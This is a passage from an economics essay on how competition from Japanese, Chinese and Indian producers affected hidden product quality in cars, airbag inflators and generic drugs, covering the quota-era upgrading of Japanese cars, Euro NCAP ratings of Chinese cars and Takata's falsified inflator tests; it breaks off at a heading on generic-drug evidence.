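*Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* (Feenstra, 1993) derives this result formally. A firm without a quota chooses the features of a car, *z*, to minimise *g*(*z*)/*f*(*z*), where *g* is the cost of making the car and *f* is the service it provides. Under a quota, the firm minimises (*g*(*z*) + *λ*)/*f*(*z*), where *λ* is the value of the right to export one more car. The larger *λ* is, the more the firm gains by adding features.

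The price index for Japanese cars in Feenstra's sample rose by 49% between 1980 and 1985, and he attributed about half of the rise to upgrading. He measured upgrading by weight, size, power and equipment such as air conditioning, and left out reliability and crash protection. He estimated that the quota itself added $434 to the price of a car in 1981 and $1,096 in 1984. Buyers valued the extra features at less than they cost, which wasted about $500 a car in 1985.

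Small Japanese trucks offer a rough check on the theory, because they faced a 25% tariff but no quota. *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra, 1988) found substantial upgrading in cars but no clear change in trucks. The quota may not explain all of the difference, because American demand was also moving towards larger cars.

American Compass, an advocacy group that favours such trade barriers, argues that the limit gave Detroit time to improve. It notes that by 1989 American firms needed 25% less labour to make a car than in 1979, and that every major Japanese carmaker had begun assembling cars in the United States. Crandall estimated that the limit raised the price of American cars by $750 to $1,000 in 1984 and 1985 and increased the industry's cash flow by $6 billion to $8 billion. He accepted that Chrysler might have failed without it.

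The timing fits the argument less well. Detroit's carmakers raised their investment between 1975 and 1981, as their profits collapsed, but cut it in 1982 and 1983, while the limit was in force. When profits returned, GM spent more than $5 billion on a computer services company and an aircraft and electronics maker. Crandall found no effect of the limit on productivity. Between 1981 and 1985, Ford and Chrysler narrowed their reliability gap with Japanese carmakers by about 20% on average, but GM made no significant progress under the same protection.

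American carmakers still faced considerable competition under the limit on Japanese imports. Those imports kept between 18% and 23% of the market from 1981 to 1986, and cars that Japanese firms built in America did not count towards the limit. Crandall thought the limit led several of those firms to open American factories two to four years earlier than they otherwise would have, and that this might prove its most lasting benefit. If so, the limit helped American quality mainly by bringing Japanese factories to America sooner. It was expensive for American consumers, who lost $10 billion to $15 billion between 1982 and 1985 by his estimate.

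### Crash safety

About two-thirds of the cars that Japan sent to America in 1980 were subcompacts, and small cars protect their occupants less well in a collision with a larger car. If a 900-kilogram car and an 1,800-kilogram car collide head-on, each travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, and stay locked together, the heavier car slows by 33 kilometres an hour. The lighter car is pushed backwards, so its velocity changes by 67 kilometres an hour.

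Leonard Evans, a safety researcher at GM, estimated in 1984 that a driver was 2.6 times as likely to die in a 900-kilogram car as in an 1,800-kilogram one. To allow for differences in how much people drove each kind of car, he compared the deaths of drivers with the deaths of people outside the car, such as pedestrians. His estimate concerns weight, so it applies to a Chevrolet Chevette as much as to a Toyota of the same weight. But since the typical Japanese import of 1980 was lighter than the typical American car, the estimate implies that the import was probably more dangerous to its occupants, although it broke down less often.

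American carmakers made their cars smaller in response to fuel prices, federal fuel-economy rules and imports. In 2002, a committee of the National Research Council concluded that the move to smaller, lighter cars had probably caused between 1,300 and 2,600 additional deaths in 1993, though two of its members disagreed. The committee did not estimate how many of these deaths were due to import competition.

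American roads nevertheless became much safer. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 5.5 in 1966 to about 3.3 in 1980, 2.1 in 1990 and 1.5 in 2000. Some of the decline came from better roads, less drunk driving and wider use of seat belts, and some came from better crash protection.

Federal rules brought much of that protection. A 1966 law led to what is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which set requirements for seat belts, steering wheels and other parts. Safety rules added an estimated $500, in 1980 dollars, to the price of an average American car between the 1968 and 1974 model years, but almost nothing on balance from 1975 to 1985. Cost is a rough measure of protection because some of the money went to bumpers and a seat-belt device that regulators soon dropped. Most of this spending came when Japanese firms had less than a tenth of the market, and the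 rules applied to imports too.

Import competition may even have delayed the adoption of airbags. American carmakers had long wanted relief from safety and pollution rules, and their losses in 1980 strengthened their case. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts, as part of a wider effort to ease regulation of the industry. State Farm, a large car insurer, challenged the decision, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the cancellation was arbitrary. A new rule took effect in stages from the 1987 model year, and Congress later required front airbags.

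Published crash tests gave manufacturers a commercial reason to exceed the legal standard. In 1979 the federal agency began releasing results from tests at 35 miles an hour, five more than the law required. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began rating cars in a test in which only part of the car's front took the impact.

Once buyers could compare cars in this way, carmakers could compete on safety as well as reliability. Chrysler made a driver's airbag standard in its American-built cars by 1990, although automatic belts would have satisfied the law. In 1992 the Christian Science Monitor reported that Cole expected technology, "especially safety technology", to distinguish carmakers. Ford, GM and European firms took part in this competition alongside the Japanese, and it began only after regulators and insurers had made crash protection visible to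 buyers. Japanese competition can therefore account for at most a small part of the improvement in crash safety.

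## Chinese cars and European crash tests

Toyota and Nissan had sold cars in America for about twenty years before anyone there published crash-test results, but Chinese carmakers came to Europe after results had become public in 1997. Their first car on sale there was the Jiangling Landwind, a two-tonne four-wheel drive. In 2005 the German motoring club ADAC crashed one and gave it zero stars out of five, a result that GoAuto's *Zero-star Landwind* (2005) called "appalling". Dealers could still sell the car because crash ratings have no legal force.

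### How Euro NCAP rates cars

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), founded in 1996, is the main source of European safety ratings. Several governments support it, along with motoring, consumer and insurance organisations. Its power as a gatekeeper comes from publishing scores of up to five stars, since it cannot ban a car. Carbuyer's *Top marks new Skoda Kodiaq and Superb achieve five star safety scores* explains that Euro NCAP buys cars anonymously and tests them to standards above the legal minimum. Carmakers also submit models for testing.

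In one test, the car and a 1,400-kilogram trolley travel towards each other, each at 50 kilometres an hour. A deformable barrier on the trolley hits half of the car's front. Other tests use a rigid wall, a barrier that strikes the side, and a pole. Testers also score how well the car protects children and pedestrians, and whether its automatic brakes prevent collisions.

A car must meet a separate threshold in each category to earn five stars from Euro NCAP. In 2025 the threshold for protecting adults was 80%, according to Business Motoring's *Skoda Elroq receives five-star Euro NCAP rating*. BMW's 2 Series Gran Coupé did well overall but scored 78% in that category, so it received four stars.

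The tests change every three years, so a carmaker that stops improving its cars will eventually lose stars. The 2023 rules added collisions with motorcycles and credit for systems that detect a child left in the car. Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) describes the latest rules, which score four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. The first two cars rated under these rules also covered about 2,000 kilometres of public roads, where testers checked how well the cars read speed-limit signs.

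### From two stars to five

Landwind returned in 2010 with a people carrier, the CV9, which it said met "the strictest European safety standards". The CV9 was the first Chinese-made car Euro NCAP tested, and it got two stars. Euro NCAP (2010) noted that the car had no side airbag, no head protection device and no electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Ten of the fourteen cars in the same round got five stars.

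A year later, two Chinese-owned brands got four stars. The Geely Emgrand EC7 scored 75% for protecting adults, and the MG6, from a British brand that Shanghai Automotive had bought, scored 73%. According to CarAdvice, the EC7 still protected the driver's feet and ankles poorly, and the MG6's airbag had too little pressure to keep the driver's head off the steering wheel. But their star ratings now matched those of some European cars. The South China Morning Post's *Flying the flag for safety* lists the Jaguar XF and the Fiat Panda among the other cars that got four stars in that round.

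As of July 2025, Chinese factories had made 13 of that year's 18 five-star cars, according to *Chinese Cars Were A Laughingstock. Now They're Dominating Safety Charts* (Dnistran, 2025). Those 13 include a Tesla, a Mini and two models from Polestar, a Chinese-owned Swedish brand. The other nine were from Chinese brands.

Chinese brands also did well under Euro NCAP's harder 2026 rules. The table averages the scores of the nine Chinese and five European cars in the July, September and November rounds. The September scores come from Euro NCAP (2026) and the November scores from Hesse (2026), in *Euro NCAP 2026*.

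| Average score, 2026 rules | Nine Chinese cars | Five European cars |
|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Crash avoidance | 77.7% | 79.8% |
| Crash protection | 89.4% | 89.6% |
| Safety after a crash | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The two groups did almost equally well, although the European one includes large, expensive models such as the BMW X5 and the Mercedes-Benz GLE. All nine Chinese cars and four of the five European cars got five stars. The fifth European car, the Cupra Raval, got four stars as standard and five with an optional safety pack.

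### Why a star was worth paying for

Buyers can't judge a car's crash protection by looking at it, and new Chinese brands also had to overcome their country's reputation. Videos of the Landwind's crash test were still online in 2011. A rating for a particular model lets a careful firm distinguish itself from careless firms in the same country without taking years to build a reputation.

Suppose better airbags cost €40 a car and the maker earns €1,500 on each sale. If buyers cannot tell the difference, the maker loses €40 on each car. But if the airbags earn the car another star, and that star raises sales by about 3%, the maker recovers the cost.

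Many carmakers resisted independent testing in 1996, arguing that such safety demands were neither practical nor affordable. Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* describes its ratings as increasingly "regarded as essential to compete in the European car market". Euro NCAP has an interest in believing this, but carmakers' spending supports it. *SUV im Crashtest* (Strubreiter, 2026) reports that carmakers wreck several pre-production cars trying to earn stars, and that those that get fewer stars have to explain why.

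Carmakers have also changed cars they could already sell legally. Kia's Venga got four stars in February 2010. Kia then altered the front structure and refined the seat belts and airbags, and by November the car had five stars. Ford improved the rear restraints of its Tourneo Courier after a three-star result in 2024, and the car rose to four. These cases show that firms will pay for a better rating, but they don't show how many extra sales it brings.

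### Faults that the tests found

The Chinese brands' progress has been uneven. Euro NCAP (2025) reported in July that the curtain airbag in Chery's Tiggo 7 had not deployed correctly in a side impact, which reduced head protection for a child in the back seat. Chery corrected the installation, but in the retest the airbag came unclipped from the rail above the window. The Tiggo 7 and the larger Tiggo 8, which shares its results, got four stars. Chery then redesigned the system at Euro NCAP's suggestion, and both cars got five.

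In another 2025 test, a seat latch failed in the MG 3. MG redesigned the part and also took action on cars it had already sold. Few owners could have discovered the weakness before a serious crash.

The Dongfeng BOX, a cheap electric hatchback from a Chinese state-owned company, did worse. Euro NCAP found that several spot welds in its body failed in the collision with the trolley, which raised doubts about how the car would hold up at higher speeds. The doors stayed locked afterwards, which could delay rescuers. The steering-wheel airbag had too little pressure to keep the driver's head off the wheel, the same fault testers had found in the MG6 fourteen years earlier. The BOX scored 69% for protecting adults and got three stars.

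Other affordable electric cars, including the BYD Dolphin Surf and the Renault 5, got four or five stars, so a low price does not explain the BOX's result. Cars from firms outside China have had such faults too. The driver's door of Hyundai's Inster came unlatched in a side impact, and Volkswagen's T-Cross got three stars in the same round as the BOX. Some American cars had done worse, with two stars for the Ford Mustang in 2017 and one for the Jeep Wrangler in 2018. Of the 108 cars that Euro NCAP rated in 2025, 76 got five stars, 30 got four and only two got three.

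### Do carmakers build to the test?

Carmakers know the tests in advance. Euro NCAP published its 2026 rules in 2025, for example. Designing for the tests still protects people in real crashes that resemble them, and frontal collisions cause more deaths and serious injuries than any other type. The 2026 rules also make it harder to tune a car narrowly to the tests, because they add computer models and sled tests that represent small, average and large adults.

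A car can earn five stars overall and still perform poorly in some areas. Euro NCAP's *AION UT 2026 Safety Rating* (2026) shows that this five-star car protected the head of a struck pedestrian or cyclist well only at the windscreen, and that protection was weak or poor in many other places. The five-star Geely E2 lost considerable points because it did not adequately protect the driver's legs in a simulated frontal crash. Its automatic brakes also worked well in some situations and badly in others. Of these weaknesses, competition for buyers is least likely to correct the poor pedestrian protection, because the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

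Weight raises a similar problem. In 2025, Euro NCAP noted that some heavier vehicles, particularly SUVs, protected their own occupants very well but could endanger people in other cars. Its frontal test rewards models that pose less danger to people in other cars, but a buyer who looks only at the star rating would not notice the difference.

The best way to check whether companies build to the test would be to see how they behave where nobody publishes ratings. Euro NCAP warns that its stars apply only to cars as equipped for Europe, and that a car sold elsewhere under the same name may differ. The E2, sold in China as the Xingyuan, was the country's best-selling car in 2025, so its European rating could mislead many buyers if the home version is weaker. Nobody appears to have published crash tests of the home and export versions under the same rules, so the size of any difference is unknown.

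Australia has its own rating programme, so its results offer a partial check. In 2011, when Geely and MG were getting four stars in Europe, Chery's J11, the cheapest SUV in Australia, had two stars, and its J1, the cheapest car of any kind there, had three. Published scores did not stop Chery from selling weak cars to people who mainly wanted a low price. More recently, one MG model got zero stars in Australia, while another, the MG HS, got five in February 2026, according to GoAuto's *Chinese marques dominate latest ANCAP results* (2026). The same brand can evidently build cars with very different levels of safety for different groups of buyers.

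Geely, Leapmotor and Zeekr also got five stars in that Australian round. Stopford points out in *Geely, Kia, Leapmotor and Zeekr among brands to score five-star safety ratings* that Euro NCAP carried out the crash tests, so these ratings add little to the European evidence.

Injury records could settle whether the star ratings reflect safety on real roads. Researchers would need to compare deaths and serious injuries in Chinese and European cars of similar weight, age and mileage. No such comparison seems to exist for Chinese cars in Europe, where many of the models are only a year or two old. The ratings therefore show how the export models perform in tests, but not yet whether people who buy them are as safe as people who buy European models.

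### Door handles and China's own rules

Many electric cars have door handles that lie flush with the body and slide out when the driver approaches. Tesla popularised the design, and Chinese firms adopted it widely. If the handle has no mechanical release and a crash cuts the power, rescuers may be unable to open the door. Crash tests check the doors only after a few standard collisions, so they may miss a handle that fails in a different crash or when the battery catches fire.

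China's industry ministry responded in January 2026 with a compulsory safety standard for car door handles, the first in the world according to *China bans fully hidden car door handles over safety concerns* (Inside China Auto, 2026). Every side door must have a mechanical release inside and out, and the outer handle must leave a space of at least 60 by 20 by 25 millimetres for a hand. The ministry wanted doors to open by hand even after a power failure, a severe collision or a battery fire (Li, *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*, 2026).

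The rule takes effect in stages. Models that carmakers submit for approval from January 2027 need the mechanical releases, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). New models must meet the whole standard from 2028, and already approved models from 2029.

In October 2026 the ministry proposed stricter rules, saying that some manufacturers had rushed out new models without enough validation, creating safety risks. AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter car design, testing rules* (2026) summarises the draft, under which the government would reject models with poor testing or false data. Carmakers would have to file details of innovative designs on models already approved by July 2027. If they failed to do so and the cars had safety hazards, they would have to stop production and recall the cars. The draft would also require physical controls for functions such as lights and wipers.

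The ministry's complaint suggests that competition at home had led some firms to save time on testing while Chinese brands were earning crash-test stars abroad. A regulator's complaint is weaker evidence than a count of failures, and the ministry did not say how many firms it meant. But the complaint fits the idea that carmakers improve what others measure and put less effort into the rest.

Euro NCAP now pays more attention to the same hazard. When it tested the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT in July 2026, it reported that the BMW's electric handles still worked after the crash and that the Zeekr's manual ones opened in every test. China's rule may have a wider effect, because any foreign carmaker that sells there must meet it. Analysts quoted in Daily Sabah's *China to ban concealed car door handles from next year* (2026) think it could lead carmakers worldwide to rethink their doors. If so,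 China's government would have improved the safety of European cars more directly than Chinese carmakers did.

### Whether European carmakers became safer in response

European brands were already getting top ratings before Chinese competition mattered. Škoda (2025) says every new model it has developed since 2008 has received five stars. Because the criteria kept getting stricter, a firm with that record must have been improving its cars long before Chinese brands had many European customers. Even in 2025, Chinese models made up only 7% of new car sales in the European Union and nearly 10% in Britain.

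As Chinese carmakers entered the European market, the share of tested cars that earned five stars fell from 82% (14 of 17) in 2023 to 68% (28 of 41) in 2024, then rose slightly to 70% (76 of 108) in 2025, all under the same rules. These ratings do not show that carmakers responded to the competition by making safer cars. They also do not show that competition lowered safety, because the 2023 sample was small and the mix of cars changed.

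Some established carmakers have kept improving. Škoda's Peaq scored 94% for crash protection in November 2026, the highest so far under the new rules, and the Mercedes-Benz GLE already meets the five-star requirements for 2027. Both companies already had strong records, and increasingly strict criteria give them a reason to improve regardless of who their rivals are.

Other incumbents have made some safety equipment optional to keep prices down. The Cupra Raval, a small electric car from the Volkswagen group, scores 66% for crash avoidance as standard and 77% with its safety pack. Its three Chinese rivals in the September round got five stars with standard equipment. Euro NCAP would have preferred Cupra to make the pack standard, but accepted it as a compromise that keeps the car affordable. The new Nissan Leaf's centre airbag, which keeps the front occupants from striking each other, is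 also optional, and its absence from the standard car helped limit the Leaf to four stars.

The Raval's crash protection is 91% with or without the pack, so Cupra saved money on sensors and software rather than on the body and airbags. Euro NCAP limits how long a carmaker can do this. To get a second rating, the carmaker must fit the pack to a minimum share of the cars it sells and, over time, make the features standard.

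The evidence is consistent with Chinese carmakers catching up to a level of safety that testers and established carmakers had already raised. Chinese competition has given Europeans more cheap cars with good safety ratings, which improves safety if the buyers would otherwise have kept an older, less safe car. Nobody has yet shown that it made established carmakers' cars safer.

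## Takata's cheaper airbag inflators

Crash tests use new cars, so they cannot reveal a part that becomes dangerous only after years on the road. Takata, a Japanese supplier, began making airbag inflators with this kind of defect in 2000. An inflator is a steel canister of solid propellant, which burns in a crash and fills the bag with gas. In some of Takata's inflators, the propellant slowly deteriorated and could then burn so fast that the canister burst and threw metal fragments at the people in the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts about 67 million recalled Takata inflators in the United States alone.

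### The offer to General Motors

In 2016 the New York Times reported how GM came to consider Takata's design. The article, which the Anchorage Daily News also ran as *The quest to save a few dollars per air bag*, relies largely on former employees of Autoliv, a Swedish-American company that supplied GM with airbags. Linda Rink, then a senior scientist at Autoliv, said that in the late 1990s GM told the company to match Takata's cheaper inflator or risk losing GM's business. Her team heard that Takata's inflators were as much as 30% cheaper per airbag module. That would have saved GM several dollars per module, about as much as the cheap part saved in the earlier $3 example.

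Autoliv's chemists took Takata's airbags apart and found that the propellant contained ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that can explode. One of them, Chris Hock, recalled igniting a mock inflator filled with the chemical: "It turned it into shrapnel." Robert Taylor, the head chemist, said the team refused to use it.

Autoliv apparently lost sales as a result. Hock said his team knew GM was getting low-cost inflators from other firms, and several of Autoliv's other customers began using Takata's new airbags in the early to mid-2000s. But Autoliv also kept supplying those customers, and the former employees did not say how much business it lost. They were also describing a competitor's product after its dangers had become public. GM declined to comment on talks before its 2009 bankruptcy.

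The experience of TRW, another airbag supplier, supports the chemists' account. TRW also used ammonium nitrate in the early 2000s, but it freeze-dried the chemical, added a valve to release excess pressure and used advanced welding to keep the inflators airtight. Paying to protect the chemical from moisture evidently reduced the savings from using it. The precautions were not cost-effective, and TRW stopped using ammonium nitrate in 2006.

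### Price or size?

Takata's airbag business was in trouble when the company chose ammonium nitrate. Its earlier airbags for Nissan had inflated too forcefully and were linked to at least 40 eye injuries. In 1997, explosions at its inflator plant in Moses Lake, Washington, forced it to buy inflators from competitors and fly them to carmakers. Mark Lillie, a former Takata engineer, told the New York Times that Takata chose ammonium nitrate partly because of cost and ignored his warnings about it.

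Takata's American subsidiary, TK Holdings (2016), gave NHTSA different reasons for using the new propellant, saying it was less toxic and allowed smaller, lighter inflators, which fitted more easily into small cars. The industry's older propellant, sodium azide, is poisonous and turns only 40% of its mass into gas, so a driver's airbag needs about 80 grams of it. The new propellant turned 92% of its mass into gas, so by proportion about 35 grams would produce the same amount.

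That comparison overstates the benefit, because Takata had largely abandoned sodium azide before it introduced ammonium nitrate. By 1998, less than 10% of its inflator products used sodium azide. Takata had been making a less toxic replacement since 1994, although it produced less gas than ammonium nitrate. Autoliv and TRW eventually adopted guanidine nitrate, which is less sensitive to moisture and temperature than ammonium nitrate.

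Size and price are also hard to separate, since a smaller inflator needs less material. *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff, describes the new inflators as both smaller and cheaper. Carmakers may have wanted both advantages, but according to Rink, GM asked Autoliv to match the price.

### How the propellant deteriorated

Takata's engineers knew of one hazard with ammonium nitrate. The pure compound changes volume as its temperature passes about 32°C, which can crack the propellant and make it burn too quickly. They added potassium nitrate to prevent this, and a German research institute later confirmed that the additive worked.

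Moisture caused a different kind of damage. Harold Blomquist, a chemist who had developed ammonium nitrate propellants at TRW, reviewed the evidence for NHTSA. He explains in *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D* that moist air slowly enters the inflator and the propellant absorbs some of the water. Daily heating and cooling then makes small crystals merge into larger ones, leaving pores in the propellant.

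Undamaged propellant burns layer by layer, which controls how fast it produces gas. In damaged propellant, hot gas enters the pores and much of the material burns at once. Pressure in the inflator normally peaks at about 40 megapascals, or 400 times atmospheric pressure. With damaged propellant, it can reach 80 to 100 megapascals, and the steel canister bursts.

The damage happens fastest in hot, humid places. Exponent, an engineering firm that Honda hired, estimated how long the type of inflator with the highest rupture rate would take to become dangerous.

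| City | Estimated years until risk of rupture |
|---|---|
| Miami | 8.3 |
| Houston | 9.0 |
| Phoenix | 11.8 |
| Washington, DC | 12.6 |
| Detroit | 14.5 |
| Denver | 19.1 |

These estimates assume that the propellant met Takata's later, stricter limit on moisture when it left the factory. Under the earlier limit, the estimate for Miami falls to 6.4 years.

Some early inflators also had manufacturing faults, such as propellant that a machine had not pressed firmly enough. But many of the inflators that burst later had no known manufacturing defects, so better workmanship alone would not have solved the problem.

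Ten carmakers commissioned their own investigation from Orbital ATK. The *Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* concluded that the ruptures required three factors together: ammonium nitrate without a drying agent, years of repeated heating in the presence of moisture, and an inflator that let moisture in. A drying agent or a better seal might have prevented many of the ruptures, or at least delayed them.

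### Why the tests missed the danger

Takata tested its propellant for longer than carmakers generally required. It heated samples to 107°C for up to 816 hours, rather than the usual 400, and put them through up to 305 temperature cycles, rather than the usual 200. The samples hardly changed, and Takata concluded that the propellant was very robust.

But heat alone dries the propellant, and the damage requires moisture. Blomquist found the same weakness in standard temperature-cycling tests. The propellant dried during the hot phase, and the air that entered during the cold phase contained very little water. Repeating these tests only made Takata more confident in a dangerous part.

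A better laboratory test could have revealed the weakness in new propellant without years of aging in a car. When investigators moistened the propellant before heating and cooling it, pores formed after several cycles.

Carmakers could not rely on experience to find the problem in time. Hewlett-Packard could compare chip suppliers within months because its computers used the chips continuously, but an inflator does nothing until a crash. The 28 known American deaths amount to about one for every 2.4 million recalled inflators. Inflators without manufacturing faults took at least about seven and a half years to rupture.

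### False test results

Takata also concealed failures that its tests did find. In 2000, some of the first inflators from its production lines burst during testing. TK Holdings admits that its final reports to carmakers left out failures or contained altered results. It says changes to the manufacturing process fixed the fault, and that later analysis showed the fault had not caused the ruptures on the road. Even if this is right, honest reports would have given carmakers a reason to examine the new design before they bought millions of inflators.

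A former engineer also accused Takata of hiding leaks in the seals that were supposed to keep moisture out of its inflators. Takata tested each inflator by filling it with helium, placing it in a vacuum and measuring how much gas escaped. The engineer told the New York Times that workers in LaGrange, Georgia, retested leaky inflators until they had no helium left to lose, then gave them new bar codes to hide the repeated tests. When he questioned this in 2001, he said, his bosses told him not to come to any more meetings. Honda said it learned of the practice only when its lawyers questioned him under oath.

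### Why no gatekeeper stopped it

The government set no requirements for making or testing inflators. Federal rules limited the forces on dummies in crash tests, and an inflator with fresh propellant could pass those tests. Carmakers wrote the inflator specifications and left much of the testing to Takata.

In 2004 a consortium led by GM, Ford and Chrysler updated its specifications to require extra stability tests for ammonium nitrate inflators. According to the New York Times, nobody appears to have enforced the requirement. It shows that American carmakers had recognised a possible problem four years before the first recall, though it came too late to disprove Honda's claim that the industry did not understand the risk in the late 1990s.

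The early ruptures also prompted little action. Takata treated ruptures in Switzerland in 2003 and Alabama in 2004 as anomalies. Honda reported the Alabama case to NHTSA, but it was one of 245 reports that year about incidents involving injury or death. The first recall came in November 2008, after three more ruptures in 2007, and covered only 3,940 American cars.

NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2009, but only into the scope and timing of the first two recalls. It closed the inquiry six months later and did not investigate the inflators again until June 2014. By then, Takata had blamed the ruptures on a series of manufacturing faults, and each explanation had limited the recall to inflators made on certain machines or on certain dates.

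Many carmakers also depended on Takata, one of the world's three largest airbag manufacturers, and 19 vehicle makers eventually had to recall its inflators. A driver who avoided one brand could easily get a Takata inflator in another. Replacing the inflators was difficult too. In 2016, seven carmakers were still fitting Takata's ammonium nitrate inflators in new models, and mechanics were replacing recalled inflators with others of the same type.

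### Deaths, recalls and penalties

Takata's airbag inflators have killed at least 28 people and injured more than 400 in the United States since 2009, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). At least 20 of the dead were in Hondas. Worldwide, at least 36 people had died by September 2024, according to ABC News' *US reports 28th death caused by exploding Takata air bag inflators*. Claims Journal reports that carmakers have recalled more than 100 million vehicles worldwide, but that may be a count of inflators, because the article also gives NHTSA's figure of 67 million inflators as a number of vehicles.

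All the American deaths involved inflators without a drying agent. In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled 1.6 million vehicles whose inflators contain one, because tests and computer models had shown early signs of deterioration. None of those inflators had burst. This time, manufacturers were testing older parts, so they could act before anyone was hurt.

Carmakers have not always agreed that a recall was necessary. GM asked NHTSA to exempt 5.9 million vehicles from a recall, arguing that the defect was inconsequential to their safety. The agency refused in 2020.

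Replacement parts can also reach cars without going through the carmakers. Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026) reports that NHTSA has linked 11 American deaths to a Chinese-made inflator that repairers fitted in place of the originals. The agency believes the victims would have survived their crashes if the inflators had worked properly.

Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017, and the court ordered it to pay $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. The total included $850 million for carmakers, $125 million for victims and a $25 million fine, according to MPR News' *Takata pleads guilty in air bag scandal, agrees to pay $1B* (2017). The fine could have reached $1.5 billion, but the judge thought this would probably bankrupt the company and would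 not help victims get paid. Prosecutors also charged three former executives with falsifying and altering test reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Takata agrees to plead guilty and pay $1 billion* (2017). In a separate 2015 agreement with NHTSA, Takata had agreed to pay a $70 million civil penalty, which could rise to $200 million if it broke the agreement.

The delay made these penalties a weak deterrent. The $1 billion comes to about $15 for each of the 67 million American inflators. A firm that discounts future costs at 10% a year would, in 2000, have valued $15 due in 2017 at about $3, no more than the few dollars by which Takata's inflator undercut Autoliv's. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, recall costs and the civil penalty, so Takata's total bill was higher. But in 2000, Takata could have hoped that nobody would trace the failures to it.

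### A foreign firm with American factories

Takata was a foreign company, but many of its inflators were not imported. It designed them at a research centre in Michigan and made propellant or inflators at factories in Washington State, Georgia and Mexico. Takata had been making seat belts in the United States since the mid-1980s, when Japanese carmakers were opening factories there. The trade publication just-auto notes that those carmakers encouraged trusted suppliers to follow them because some American parts had quality problems. The movement of Japanese manufacturing to America had made cars more reliable, but it also brought the supplier of the dangerous inflators.

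Autoliv kept its own standard despite Takata's lower price, but the average inflator became more dangerous because carmakers bought more from Takata. Those carmakers could have commissioned an examination like the one Autoliv's chemists had done. The chemists understood that Autoliv had warned other carmakers, although Honda, Mitsubishi and Toyota said they had found no relevant information from that period.

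Buyers could easily have dismissed such a warning, because a supplier has a commercial reason to call a cheaper competitor's product dangerous. An independent laboratory could have settled the matter by testing moistened propellant. Without that evidence, Autoliv could not prove to buyers that its inflator was worth a few dollars more, and it lost sales because of its caution.

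## Indian and Chinese generic medicines in the American market

About nine in ten American prescriptions are for generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Many of these drugs come from India or China, but patients usually cannot find out which factory made their pills. *The Geography of Prescription Pharmaceuticals Supplied to the U.S* (Kaygisiz, Shivdasani and colleagues, 2019) notes that drug companies commonly treat the place of manufacture as a trade secret.

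Before the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 made generics much easier to approve, brand-name drugs filled about four-fifths of American prescriptions. Price competition among generic makers later moved much of the manufacturing abroad, and by 2020, 74% of the plants making active ingredients were overseas. Ben Teasdale, David Light and Kevin Schulman gave these figures in a 2022 article in *Circulation*. Clark-Joseph (2026), in *Poisoned Pills*, attached the article to his Senate testimony. He and Light founded Valisure, a commercial drug-testing laboratory, so both have a financial interest in the subject.

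### How the FDA approves a generic

The maker of a new drug must show in clinical trials that the drug works and is acceptably safe. A generic maker does not have to repeat those trials, but it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the brand-name drug and reaches the blood equally well (bioequivalence).

Researchers typically give the generic and the brand-name drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers at different times and take blood samples over the following hours. They compare the two versions on the highest concentration of the drug in the blood and on total exposure over time. For both measures, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to brand must lie between 80% and 125%. A generic that averages 86% of the brand's exposure therefore fails if its interval runs from 78% to 95%.

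The volunteers take pills from a batch made before approval, so their blood samples cannot show how well the company makes the drug ten years later. After approval, the company tests its own batches, and the FDA relies mainly on inspections and reports of harm.

State laws generally let a pharmacist substitute an equivalent generic for the brand unless the doctor objects, and insurers usually insist on it. The FDA tells patients that they can take a generic as "an equal substitute" for the brand, and Merion West's *Is There a Problem with Our Generic Drugs?* attributes the practice of switching between manufacturers to the same idea. A pharmacy can change suppliers from one month to the next and has good reason to pick the cheapest.

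George Ball, a professor at Indiana University who once managed medical factories, told senators that one company can make a drug with trained staff, good equipment and the best raw materials, while another makes the same design with poorly trained staff and equipment that is out of calibration (Ball, 2025, *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*). Hardly anyone who buys, prescribes or takes the drug can tell the two versions apart, so the companies compete almost entirely on price and gain little by making a better version.

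### Linking drugs to factories

Until recently, researchers could not test whether this competition harmed patients, because they did not know where each drug was made. The FDA has this information but will not release it, even under freedom of information law. In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) identified the factories using the Structured Product Labeling database, a public collection of drug labels whose files include a factory code. They then used each drug's approval number to link it to the FDA's adverse event reports.

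According to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*, the researchers' sample of 2,443 drugs included 1,284 from emerging economies and 1,159 from advanced ones. India made 93% of the drugs from emerging economies, and the United States made most of those from advanced economies. The researchers matched drugs that had exactly the same active ingredient, dosage form (such as tablet or injection) and route into the body. They counted only reports with serious outcomes, including hospitalisation, disability and death.

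The Indian-made drugs had 54% more of these reports than the equivalent American-made ones. This figure is adjusted for the volume of each drug sold and other factors, according to a joint news release from the researchers' universities, published by the Kelley School of Business. If a group of American-made drugs drew 100 serious reports, comparable Indian-made drugs would draw about 154. The figure does not measure the risk to any one patient, which could be very small in both cases.

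Older drugs accounted for the entire difference, which fits Shapiro's model well. A generic's price usually falls as more companies begin to make it, and the lower profit gives each of them more reason to cut costs by reducing hidden quality.

### Could the reports be misleading?

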